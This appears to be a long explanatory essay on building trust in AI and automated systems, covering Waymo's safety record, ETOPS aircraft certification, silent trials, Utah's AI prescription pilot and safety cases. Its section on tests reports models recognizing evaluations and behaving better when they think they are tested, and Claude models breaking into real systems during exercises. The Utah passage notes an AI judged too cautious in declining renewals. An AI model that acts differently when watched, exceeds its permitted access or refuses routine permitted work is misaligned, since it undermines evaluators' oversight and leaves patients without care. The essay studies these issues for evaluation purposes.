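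If she starts at 50%, she needs about 300 million clean miles to become 95% sure that the system is ten times safer. If she starts at 80%, she needs about 160 million, and if she starts at 90%, about 76 million.

Her starting confidence has to rest on evidence, such as tests in a simulator or the record of a very similar system. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must be almost that confident before the test begins. Regulators who approve flight software therefore depend heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked it.

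### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any driverless car company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that, compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the figures in September, and they were still the latest in late November.

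The percentages imply three serious crashes for Waymo against about 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 7.8/271.3, or about 0.029 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so even at the upper bound Waymo's rate would be about 86% lower. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but a flaw in the comparison could.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Self-driving car companies had to report even scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22%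 of them. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, although the method was different. Both studies took the mileage from Waymo.

One objection to the injury comparison is that many of Waymo's cars are empty. A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty cars cannot explain the drop in airbag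 crashes.

Critics also object to the benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the safety of human drivers far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a system "safe". The right comparison depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know how they compare with its existing traffic. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober, professional driver needs a comparison with such drivers, and Waymo knows of no public data that would allow one.

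#### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At least two fatal crashes occurred during the 271.3 million miles. In January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right in Tempe, Arizona, according to the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and died.

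A third death came in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, when an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). Nothing in these accounts suggests that Waymo's driving caused any of the deaths, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, which a fair comparison with human averages requires.

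Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts a two-car crash once for each car and partly because it excludes freeways, where deaths per mile are lower. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of their being in two or fewer. This is only a rough check because the cities and years do not match exactly. It suggests Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but the evidence is much weaker than for serious injuries.

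### A clean record in one city

In September 2025, Waymo (2025) did not compare its cars with human drivers in Atlanta "due to limited miles". By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 8.624 million miles there without a crash causing serious injury or death. The human benchmark for the area is 0.22 such crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes of this kind over the same distance (8.624 × 0.22).

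If the expected number is 1.9, the chance of having none is e^−1.9, or about 15%. Average drivers would therefore match Waymo's perfect record about one time in seven. Waymo rounded the benchmark to two decimal places, so the expected number could be anywhere from about 1.85 to 1.94, which puts the chance between 14% and 16%.

The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. The upper bound for Atlanta is 3/8.624, or about 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles there without a serious crash to bring the bound down to 0.22.

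Waymo may not get the miles it needs in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. In October 2026 a speeding car there hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it, and two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If the police also classed the injuries as serious, Atlanta has had one such crash, and Waymo will need about 21.6 million miles with no others.

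Less severe crashes happen often enough to show a clear difference sooner. Waymo's rates in Atlanta imply about 7 crashes with any injury, compared with about 56 for human drivers, and 2 crashes with an airbag going off, compared with about 24. So there is already good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often in Atlanta, and the local evidence is inconclusive only for the worst crashes.

A small local record can also make a system look worse than it is. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that rate was based on two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

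#### Borrowing from other cities

The record from the other four areas is evidence about Waymo's safety in Atlanta if its advantage over human drivers is about the same there. Waymo's overall rate of serious crashes is about 5% of the human rate. At that rate in Atlanta, its cars would average 0.1 serious crashes in 8.6 million miles and would have a 91% chance of having none, about six times the 15% chance for average human drivers.

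Suppose Waymo's record in the other areas made someone 90% confident that its advantage would carry over to Atlanta, and she thought that otherwise its cars would do no better there than average drivers. The clean record multiplies her starting odds of 9 to 1 by six. They become 54 to 1, so she should now be about 98% confident. Someone who thought the other areas were no guide to Atlanta, and started at 50%, would reach only about 86%.

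There is some evidence that a safety record in one place carries over to others. Waymo has had 65% to 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in all five areas studied. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, thinks this consistency strengthens the conclusions. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later. Waymo has suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Millions of miles on dry roads in Phoenix provide little evidence of how the cars will handle flooded streets.

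The same limit applies to the whole record. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, and the five areas get little snow. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. These limits don't make the 95% figure wrong, but they are reasons not to apply it to freeways or snowy roads.

### What the count leaves out

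A record can also mislead by omitting some failures. In October 2025, near the Golden Gate Bridge, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, where it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

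Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also omit such crashes, but the exclusion may still favor Waymo, whose cars tend to make this kind of mistake. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Most of the crashes seemed to be other drivers' fault, and when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place.

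The count of serious crashes also depends on police reports. If Waymo cannot get a report in time, it lists the severity as unknown. Only three serious crashes are on record, so adding three missed ones would double the rate, though it would still be about 90% below the human rate.

People also need to know how much a system has been used. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 100 million miles but a terrible one over 100,000. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the other companies do not publish their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

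In medicine, the outcome lag, the delay between making a decision and learning whether it was right, can last years. Suppose hospitals use a model to read mammograms, and it clears 3,000 women in one day. If none of them turns out to have cancer, the hospitals will eventually be able to put an upper bound of one in a thousand on the rate of missed cancers among patients the model clears. But a missed tumor may take two years to cause symptoms, so the next day the model still has almost no track record, and reading more mammograms per day would not shorten the wait.

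### Whether an update resets the record

A track record applies to the version of the software that produced it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo crash report from January 2026 that lists version 10 of the company's driving system, and one from June that lists version 11. Waymo's comparison combines the miles from all versions. Waymo says that separating them would leave too little data on each, and that safety researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' automatic brakes together in the same way.

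A system's track record still counts after a small update whose effects engineers can trace, such as a correction to the map of one street, even though nobody has yet seen the new version at work. Retraining a neural network can change its behavior in situations the engineers weren't thinking about, so the old record then justifies only some starting confidence in the new version. How much depends on how extensive the change was and how well the developer has tested for side effects. The same applies to bad records. Epic's second sepsis tool used a different algorithm, so the first tool's failures were weak evidence against it.

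A large fleet can build a new track record quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would take about three and a half weeks to drive the 14 million clean miles needed to show that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths would take 16 months. Waymo will probably have replaced the version by then, so at the fleet's present size, no single version is likely to build up a conclusive record on deaths.

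Waymo's cars drove more than a third of their miles in the first half of 2026. An earlier update (Waymo, 2026) covered just over 170 million miles, through the end of 2025, and reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes. The cars then drove about 100 million more miles in six months, and the reduction rose to 95%. Judging from the rounded figures, all three serious crashes appear to have happened before 2026. If so, the software in use during the first half of 2026 had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 21. Police reports on some recent crashes may still be pending, but these six months are much better evidence about the current software than the combined total is.

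### Many copies with the same faults

Waymo can build a record this quickly because its cars run largely the same software, so the miles one car drives are evidence about all the others. Human drivers cannot combine their records this way, because other people's safe driving does not show that a new driver is safe.

But the copies also share their faults. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, and the recall covered the whole group. In Wuhan in April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over the city at about the same time, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI.

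Suppose each of 4,000 human drivers has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. About four will break down each day, and tow trucks will deal with them. Now suppose the cars in a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis never break down individually, but there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that they all stop at once. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but on the day the fleet stops, it may block every ambulance in the city. The fleet also has a 48% chance of going two years without such a day, and its record would then look perfect.

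The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, and in this example the cars are not. To estimate the risk that a whole fleet fails in a storm, you have to count storms. If a thousand cars each drive a hundred miles in each of ten storms, they have driven a million miles in bad weather, but in only ten storms. If none of those storms causes a mass failure, the upper bound on the risk is still about 26% per storm, and adding another thousand cars would not lower it. (The 3/N shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate when N is small.)

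Goldman similarly argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's word alone. A hospital that asks five copies of one model for a second opinion likewise gets little more evidence than it would from one copy.

Using systems from different developers helps if they fail in different situations. Butler and Finelli considered this approach for aircraft, where several teams would write separate programs for the same job and the aircraft would use the majority output. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different teams can make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest parts of a problem. Showing that the programs fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing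 as Butler and Finelli had already found infeasible.

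## Evidence that can stand in for a track record

Regulators rely on evidence from design and testing for whole aircraft as well as for flight software. For one kind of flight, US rules specify how much in-service experience this evidence can replace.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but the pilots then need to land before the other fails. US rules therefore keep these airliners within an hour's flying time of a suitable airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes more. The industry calls flights beyond that limit ETOPS, for extended operations. Each approval has its own limit, such as 120 or 180 minutes from an airport.

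Under the older guidance described in the Federal Register (2003), a type of aircraft normally qualified for 120-minute routes once its engines had run for 250,000 hours in service worldwide. It qualified for 180-minute routes after at least a year of flying 120-minute routes. Each aircraft has two engines, so 250,000 engine-hours is 125,000 hours of flight, which thirty aircraft flying 11 to 12 hours a day would reach in about a year.

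The current rules, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, give manufacturers of twin-engine aircraft three ways to qualify. The service experience method still requires 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if there is other good evidence, such as experience with another aircraft. It also limits in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours to 0.05 for 120 minutes, 0.02 (one in 50,000 hours) for 180 minutes, and 0.01 for anything beyond 180.

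The second method, Early ETOPS, requires no time in service. The manufacturer must show how the new design avoids problems that affected its earlier aircraft, test any technology it has not used before, and fly the aircraft through diversions of the maximum length, some of them on one engine. The engine must also complete at least 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and three simulated diversions, according to LegalFix's copy of the engine rule. Mechanics then take the engine apart and inspect it.

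The third method combines the two. It requires 15,000 engine-hours in service, which the same thirty aircraft would reach in about three weeks. The manufacturer must also meet the Early ETOPS requirements, except that a shorter flight test replaces the full set of demonstration flights.

### How the Boeing 777 qualified

The Early ETOPS method grew out of the Boeing 777. Boeing wanted 180-minute ETOPS approval from the day the aircraft entered service in 1995. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* thought that without this approval, the 777 would have been much harder to sell for two years.

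The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) acknowledged that new aircraft had generally needed a period in service to reveal problems that certification had missed. In place of that period, the FAA set five requirements:

- Boeing had to design the engine systems to prevent shutdowns in flight. Earlier rules had required only that the aircraft could survive one.
- It had to identify what had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft, and design the 777 to avoid those problems.
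- It had to test the fixes, run an engine of each type through 3,000 simulated flights, and fly an aircraft with each type of engine 1,000 times as an airline would.
- Failures during the test flights had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
- It had to fix every problem that could affect safety on these routes before approval, and track new problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

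The last figure is the number of hours an aircraft normally needed before its first approval, so the 777 built up the usual record after approval instead. During that time, Boeing also had to run one engine through test cycles faster than any engine in service, so that signs of wear would appear there first. The journalist Guy Norris reported that United Airlines flew 90 of the 1,000 test flights and that the program included a three-hour flight on one engine.

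Two of the seven parties who commented on the plan opposed 180-minute approval without some experience in service. One wanted engines with new technology to accumulate 50,000 engine-hours first. Another commenter objected that no test program could demonstrate such low failure rates statistically. The FAA agreed, so it set no numerical limit on shutdowns during the tests.

By a rough calculation, the tests fell far short of proof. If the 1,000 flights averaged three hours, they added up to 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.5 per 1,000 hours, 25 times the limit for 180 minutes. The usual record is not proof by that standard either. A fleet that just met the limit would have five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, and its upper bound would be about twice the limit.

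#### Why the substitution worked

The FAA could rely on tests because engineers knew a lot about how engines fail. Among aircraft it had already evaluated for these routes, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights. Most failures came from faults in design or manufacturing and few were random. A design fault is present in every engine of that type, so running one engine for long enough can reveal a fault that thousands of others share. (The 99% may be too high if few of those aircraft had flown much more than 3,000 times, because later problems would have had little chance to appear.)

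The 777's engines also resembled earlier ones. One commenter said that no completely new aircraft and engine had been reliable enough for 180 minutes when it entered service. The FAA replied that every engine since the first turbines had drawn on earlier designs, and pointed to the Airbus A320. The A320 had only two engine shutdowns in its first two years, but four months after it entered service its shutdown rate was seven times the 180-minute limit, because the fleet had flown so little.

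Finally, the FAA could order changes if problems appeared later. Manufacturers that use the Early ETOPS method today must still report problems promptly and propose a solution to each, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule.

By 2011 the 777 fleet had made more than two million ETOPS flights, according to Boeing (2011). But in 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow because ice had blocked the flow of fuel. The tests had not revealed this danger, and British investigators found that certification had not covered it because nobody had recognized it. More than twelve years of service had not revealed it either, so requiring the usual service record first would not have prevented the accident.

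AI developers can copy the monitoring fairly easily, but the FAA's knowledge of when faults appear is much harder to copy. Nobody can yet say, for example, that 99% of a language model's serious faults will show up within its first million test conversations.

### Silent trials

A hospital can test an AI system on its own patients without exposing them to the system's mistakes. In a silent trial, the system makes predictions about patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them do not see the predictions.

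*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys with blockages, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. Without the trial, doctors might have discovered the problem only after acting on the model's predictions.

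Silent trials can find such problems because they include the hospital's actual patients, equipment and working habits, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) points out. They also show whether the data reach the system early enough for a prediction to be useful. If the hospital follows up on the patients' outcomes, the cases count toward a track record for the predictions, just as cases in ordinary use do.

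But a silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do with the predictions. Suppose a tool correctly identifies 50 patients with sepsis, and doctors were already treating 45 of them. The tool looks excellent in the trial but can help at most five patients. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends using silent trials to measure something closely related to the outcome that matters, and prospective trials, ideally randomized ones, to test whether patients do better.

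Like other records, a silent trial also shows only the results of what doctors chose to do, not how an infant who had surgery would have done without it. The problem is worse for a system that acts in several steps. Microsoft's diagnostic system chooses each question based on the previous answers, but in a silent trial nobody would ask the patient its questions.

Hospitals do not yet have a common standard for these trials. A 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, discussed in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), found that studies varied widely in the terms they used and in what they reported, and that no formal guidance existed. When a hospital hears that a tool has passed a silent trial, it should therefore ask how many patients the trial covered, how researchers checked the outcomes, and whether they changed the model partway through.

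### Supervised starts

At some point a system has to act on real cases. Medical training handles this step by reducing supervision separately for each task, through what educators call entrustment decisions. In a common scheme, a trainee first watches a task, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee might stitch wounds alone but still need a supervisor beside her to place a line in a major vein.

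Supervisors rely partly on work they have watched when they decide whether a trainee can work alone, but they cannot watch every kind of case. They also need to know whether she notices when she is out of her depth and calls for help. A trainee who does can safely work alone sooner, because her supervisor will hear about many of the cases nobody planned for.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that he does not oppose AI prescribing, but that it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of training and testing (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

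#### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew residents' prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The state suspends enforcement of some licensing rules for 12 months. The system can renew 192 medicines, including blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control pills, for up to 90 days at a time. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

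A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system also checks a national database of prescriptions. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement applies these numbers to the pilot as a whole, but Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) puts the first stage at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. With nine classes on the approved list, that would mean 2,250 reviews.

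The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 medicines is little more than one patient per medicine. Even 250 reviews of a single class would give little evidence about rare errors. If the system made a dangerous renewal once in every 1,000 cases, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but its description of the phases sets no score that the system must reach before supervision is relaxed.

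About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways someone might misuse the system, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

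The 97% figure is generous because only cases with an objection got a second review, and one approval was enough for a renewal to count as appropriate. If half of all doctors would object to a renewal, both reviewers would object only a quarter of the time, so it would count as appropriate three times out of four. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about an important symptom, they might have had no way of knowing. In the British trial of medical advice, much of the trouble began with information that users left out.

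Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes later data that the Utah radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals were reviewed, but it would be about 2% if the number was 600 and higher if it was smaller. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but a patient on the wrong dose of a thyroid drug may take months to notice anything. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians review the results.

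In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had not heard about the agreement beforehand. According to ABC News, its members learned of the pilot from news reports of the launch and called on the state to halt it because of the risks of side effects and drug interactions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot going and later set up a working group with the board.

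Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, raised a different problem. Some drugs on the list require blood tests to be used safely, but nothing that Doctronic or the state has published shows that the system has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Under the agreement, the AI asks whether a patient has had the appropriate tests, but a patient may have had a test without knowing that the result was bad. Reviewing more cases would not solve this if the reviewers cannot see the results either.

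By October, Utah had expanded its experiment to include pilots with Legion, Nolla and August, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Safety cases

A developer with evidence from simulations, silent trials and supervised use may still need to show that it is enough to justify release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. It starts with a main claim, such as that a car can drive in Phoenix without unreasonable risk, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might include that the car reliably stops for pedestrians at night, and that the developer would quickly find out if it did not. Reviewers can then look for weak evidence or for dangers the developer has left out. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil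 platforms.

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its driving system is ready, and its crash data later show whether that judgment was right. A safety case is especially useful for software that changes often, because the developer can update the case for each new version before that version has a track record.

The argument can be poor, however, if the people who write it already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and this made them less careful about the other evidence.

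### When a system behaves differently in tests

Test results are useful only if the system will behave the same way in service. A jet engine cannot detect whether it is in a test or on a passenger flight, but Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The deception was discovered after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

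A language model may recognize a test without being programmed to, for instance because the scenario is too neat or the names look invented. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real.

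Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real cases. In testing, it recognizes nine out of ten cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those, so its measured failure rate is 0.1%. A developer that runs a million more tests will measure that 0.1% very precisely and still underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude models that broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their environment was real. In an actual simulation, the same actions would have harmed nobody, so a developer might have recorded them as a success.

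Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real requests. A silent trial uses real cases, so it contains fewer signs that it is a test, but it is useful mainly for systems that give predictions or advice. For systems that act, more of the evidence has to come from monitoring after release.

A regulator could start by comparing common behaviors before and after supervision is relaxed. Doctronic's system declined to renew 28% of requests while physicians checked every decision. If that rate fell to 15% once they stopped, and the company had not changed the settings, the state would have reason to investigate before any patient came to harm. This comparison would not detect a rare dangerous renewal, and once physicians review only 5% to 10% of cases, they will probably miss it too.

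## Whether the four kinds are really distinct

When physicians review Doctronic's renewals, Utah gains evidence about the system, but the system gets no better at renewing prescriptions. Earned trust can therefore grow while knowledge and skill stay the same. If all four kinds are distinct, each of the others should also be able to change while the rest stay the same. The best-documented cases of this come from human work, especially in hospitals.

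### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operate at more than one hospital. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used this to find out how much of a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another. A surgeon who works at two hospitals in the same month has the same general experience at both. People who change jobs are harder to study because they are older and more experienced when they start the new one.

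Their working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. About 30% of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals in an average quarter, while the nurses, anesthesiologists and technicians typically worked at only one. Huckman and Pisano estimated how each patient's chance of dying in the hospital depended on the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, at that hospital and elsewhere. They adjusted for the patient's condition and the earlier death rates of the surgeon and the hospital.

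They estimated that ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, and ten more at other hospitals with less than 1% lower odds. The second estimate is imprecise because the data are compatible with anything from 9% lower odds to 10% higher. But if operations at other hospitals helped just as much, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

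Local calibration might explain part of this. A surgeon who knows how often this hospital's patients bleed or get infections after surgery can better choose whom to operate on and what to watch for. But her colleagues do most of the hospital's operations, and their cases contain the same information. If she mainly learned local rates, it shouldn't matter so much whether she had done the operations herself.

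Familiarity with the team is a better explanation. Huckman and Pisano cite research showing that well-established surgical teams can often operate with little talking. They also considered influence, since a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best nurses and anesthesiologists. When they added the surgeon's share of the hospital's operations as a rough measure of influence, the benefit of operating at that hospital shrank by about a fifth, and the gap between operating there and operating elsewhere became less certain. The 2006 article calls its evidence for familiarity "preliminary".

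The data can't exclude another explanation. Some surgeons and teams may have suited each other from the first day, and the surgeons may then have taken more of their patients to the hospital where things went well. In that case experience would have had little to do with the good results.

The effect is also modest. Huckman and Pisano considered a surgeon with a 3% patient death rate who did 60% of her operations at one hospital and 40% at another. They calculated that moving all her operations to the first hospital would lower that rate by about 0.3 percentage points. So the physician who moved to a new city probably kept most of her skill but lost the part that depended on working with her old team.

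This gives the Joint Commission a good reason to require evidence of a physician's work at the hospital granting her privileges. One surgeon, whom Huckman and Pisano picked as a stark example, lost one of 143 patients at one hospital and five of 74 at another. Differences in the patients' health explained only part of the gap. With so few deaths, luck may explain much of the rest, but the second hospital would have been unwise to rely on his record at the first.

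### What a long career does to knowledge and skill

Doctors with long careers don't do better on every measure, which suggests that experience is not a single thing. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only two evaluations favored experience, one of them on just some of its outcomes.

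The results were most consistent for declarative knowledge, where all 12 evaluations favored younger or more recently trained doctors. In one survey about heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin. They were also less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their methods during training and do not regularly update them. A language model with fixed weights also does not update what it learned in training.

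Most of these studies compared older and younger doctors at one time instead of following the same doctors through their careers. The older doctors had trained before evidence-based medicine became standard, so Choudhry and colleagues warned that the gap might shrink as a newer generation aged. Later results are more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed 63 evaluations published from 2004 to 2020 and found that 43% linked experience to better care at least partly, 35% showed no association and 22% linked it to worse care. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. The two reviews counted different kinds of outcomes, so the change may not be due to a new generation of doctors.

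Two large American studies suggest why surgery might differ. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, examined 736,537 admissions of older patients for medical conditions. The doctors were hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients and work scheduled shifts, so a patient's doctor depended largely on when she arrived. Within 30 days, 10.8% of patients treated by doctors under 40 had died, compared with 12.1% of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over, a difference of about one death for every 77 patients.

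Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2018), in *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients*, found the opposite among 892,187 patients who had emergency or urgent operations. The death rate was 6.6% for patients of surgeons under 40 and 6.3% for patients of surgeons aged 60 or over. They suggest that the contrast may arise because knowledge matters relatively more in medicine and procedural skill relatively more in surgery. If so, decades in practice left physicians' knowledge out of date but improved surgeons' skill, which would be good evidence that knowledge and skill are distinct.

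The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. The difference among surgeons is small, it did not appear in planned operations, and surgeons with poor results may stop operating before they turn 60. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found the same general pattern, but only three concerned medical care, and all 17 had at least a moderate risk of bias.

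Age also made no difference among hospitalists who treated more than about 200 patients a year. It mattered most among those who treated fewer than 90, whose patients had 19% higher odds of dying for each additional ten years of the doctor's age. Perhaps busy doctors keep up to date because they see so many cases, or doctors who have fallen behind get fewer patients. Either way, years in practice are a poor measure of a doctor's current ability.

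### The objection that skill is a kind of knowledge

Some philosophers think Ryle was wrong to separate knowing how from knowing that. The best-known argument, in Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001), starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to park knows a fact, for example that there is a space behind the station. Someone who knows whom to call also knows a fact. By the same pattern, someone who knows how to swim knows that a particular way of moving in the water is a way for her to swim.

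The obvious difficulty is that a person who has never swum can watch a swimmer, correctly think "that is a way for me to swim", and still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that people can grasp the same fact in different ways. A man who sees burning trousers in a mirror, for example, will act differently once he realizes they are his own. In their view, the swimmer grasps the fact about swimming in a practical way that guides her movements, and the onlooker does not.

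Language models give the objection some extra support. A model's knowledge and skill are in the same weights, and nobody can point to a separate place for each. Written instructions also raised agents' success rates considerably in SkillsBench, so at least some skill can be put into words.

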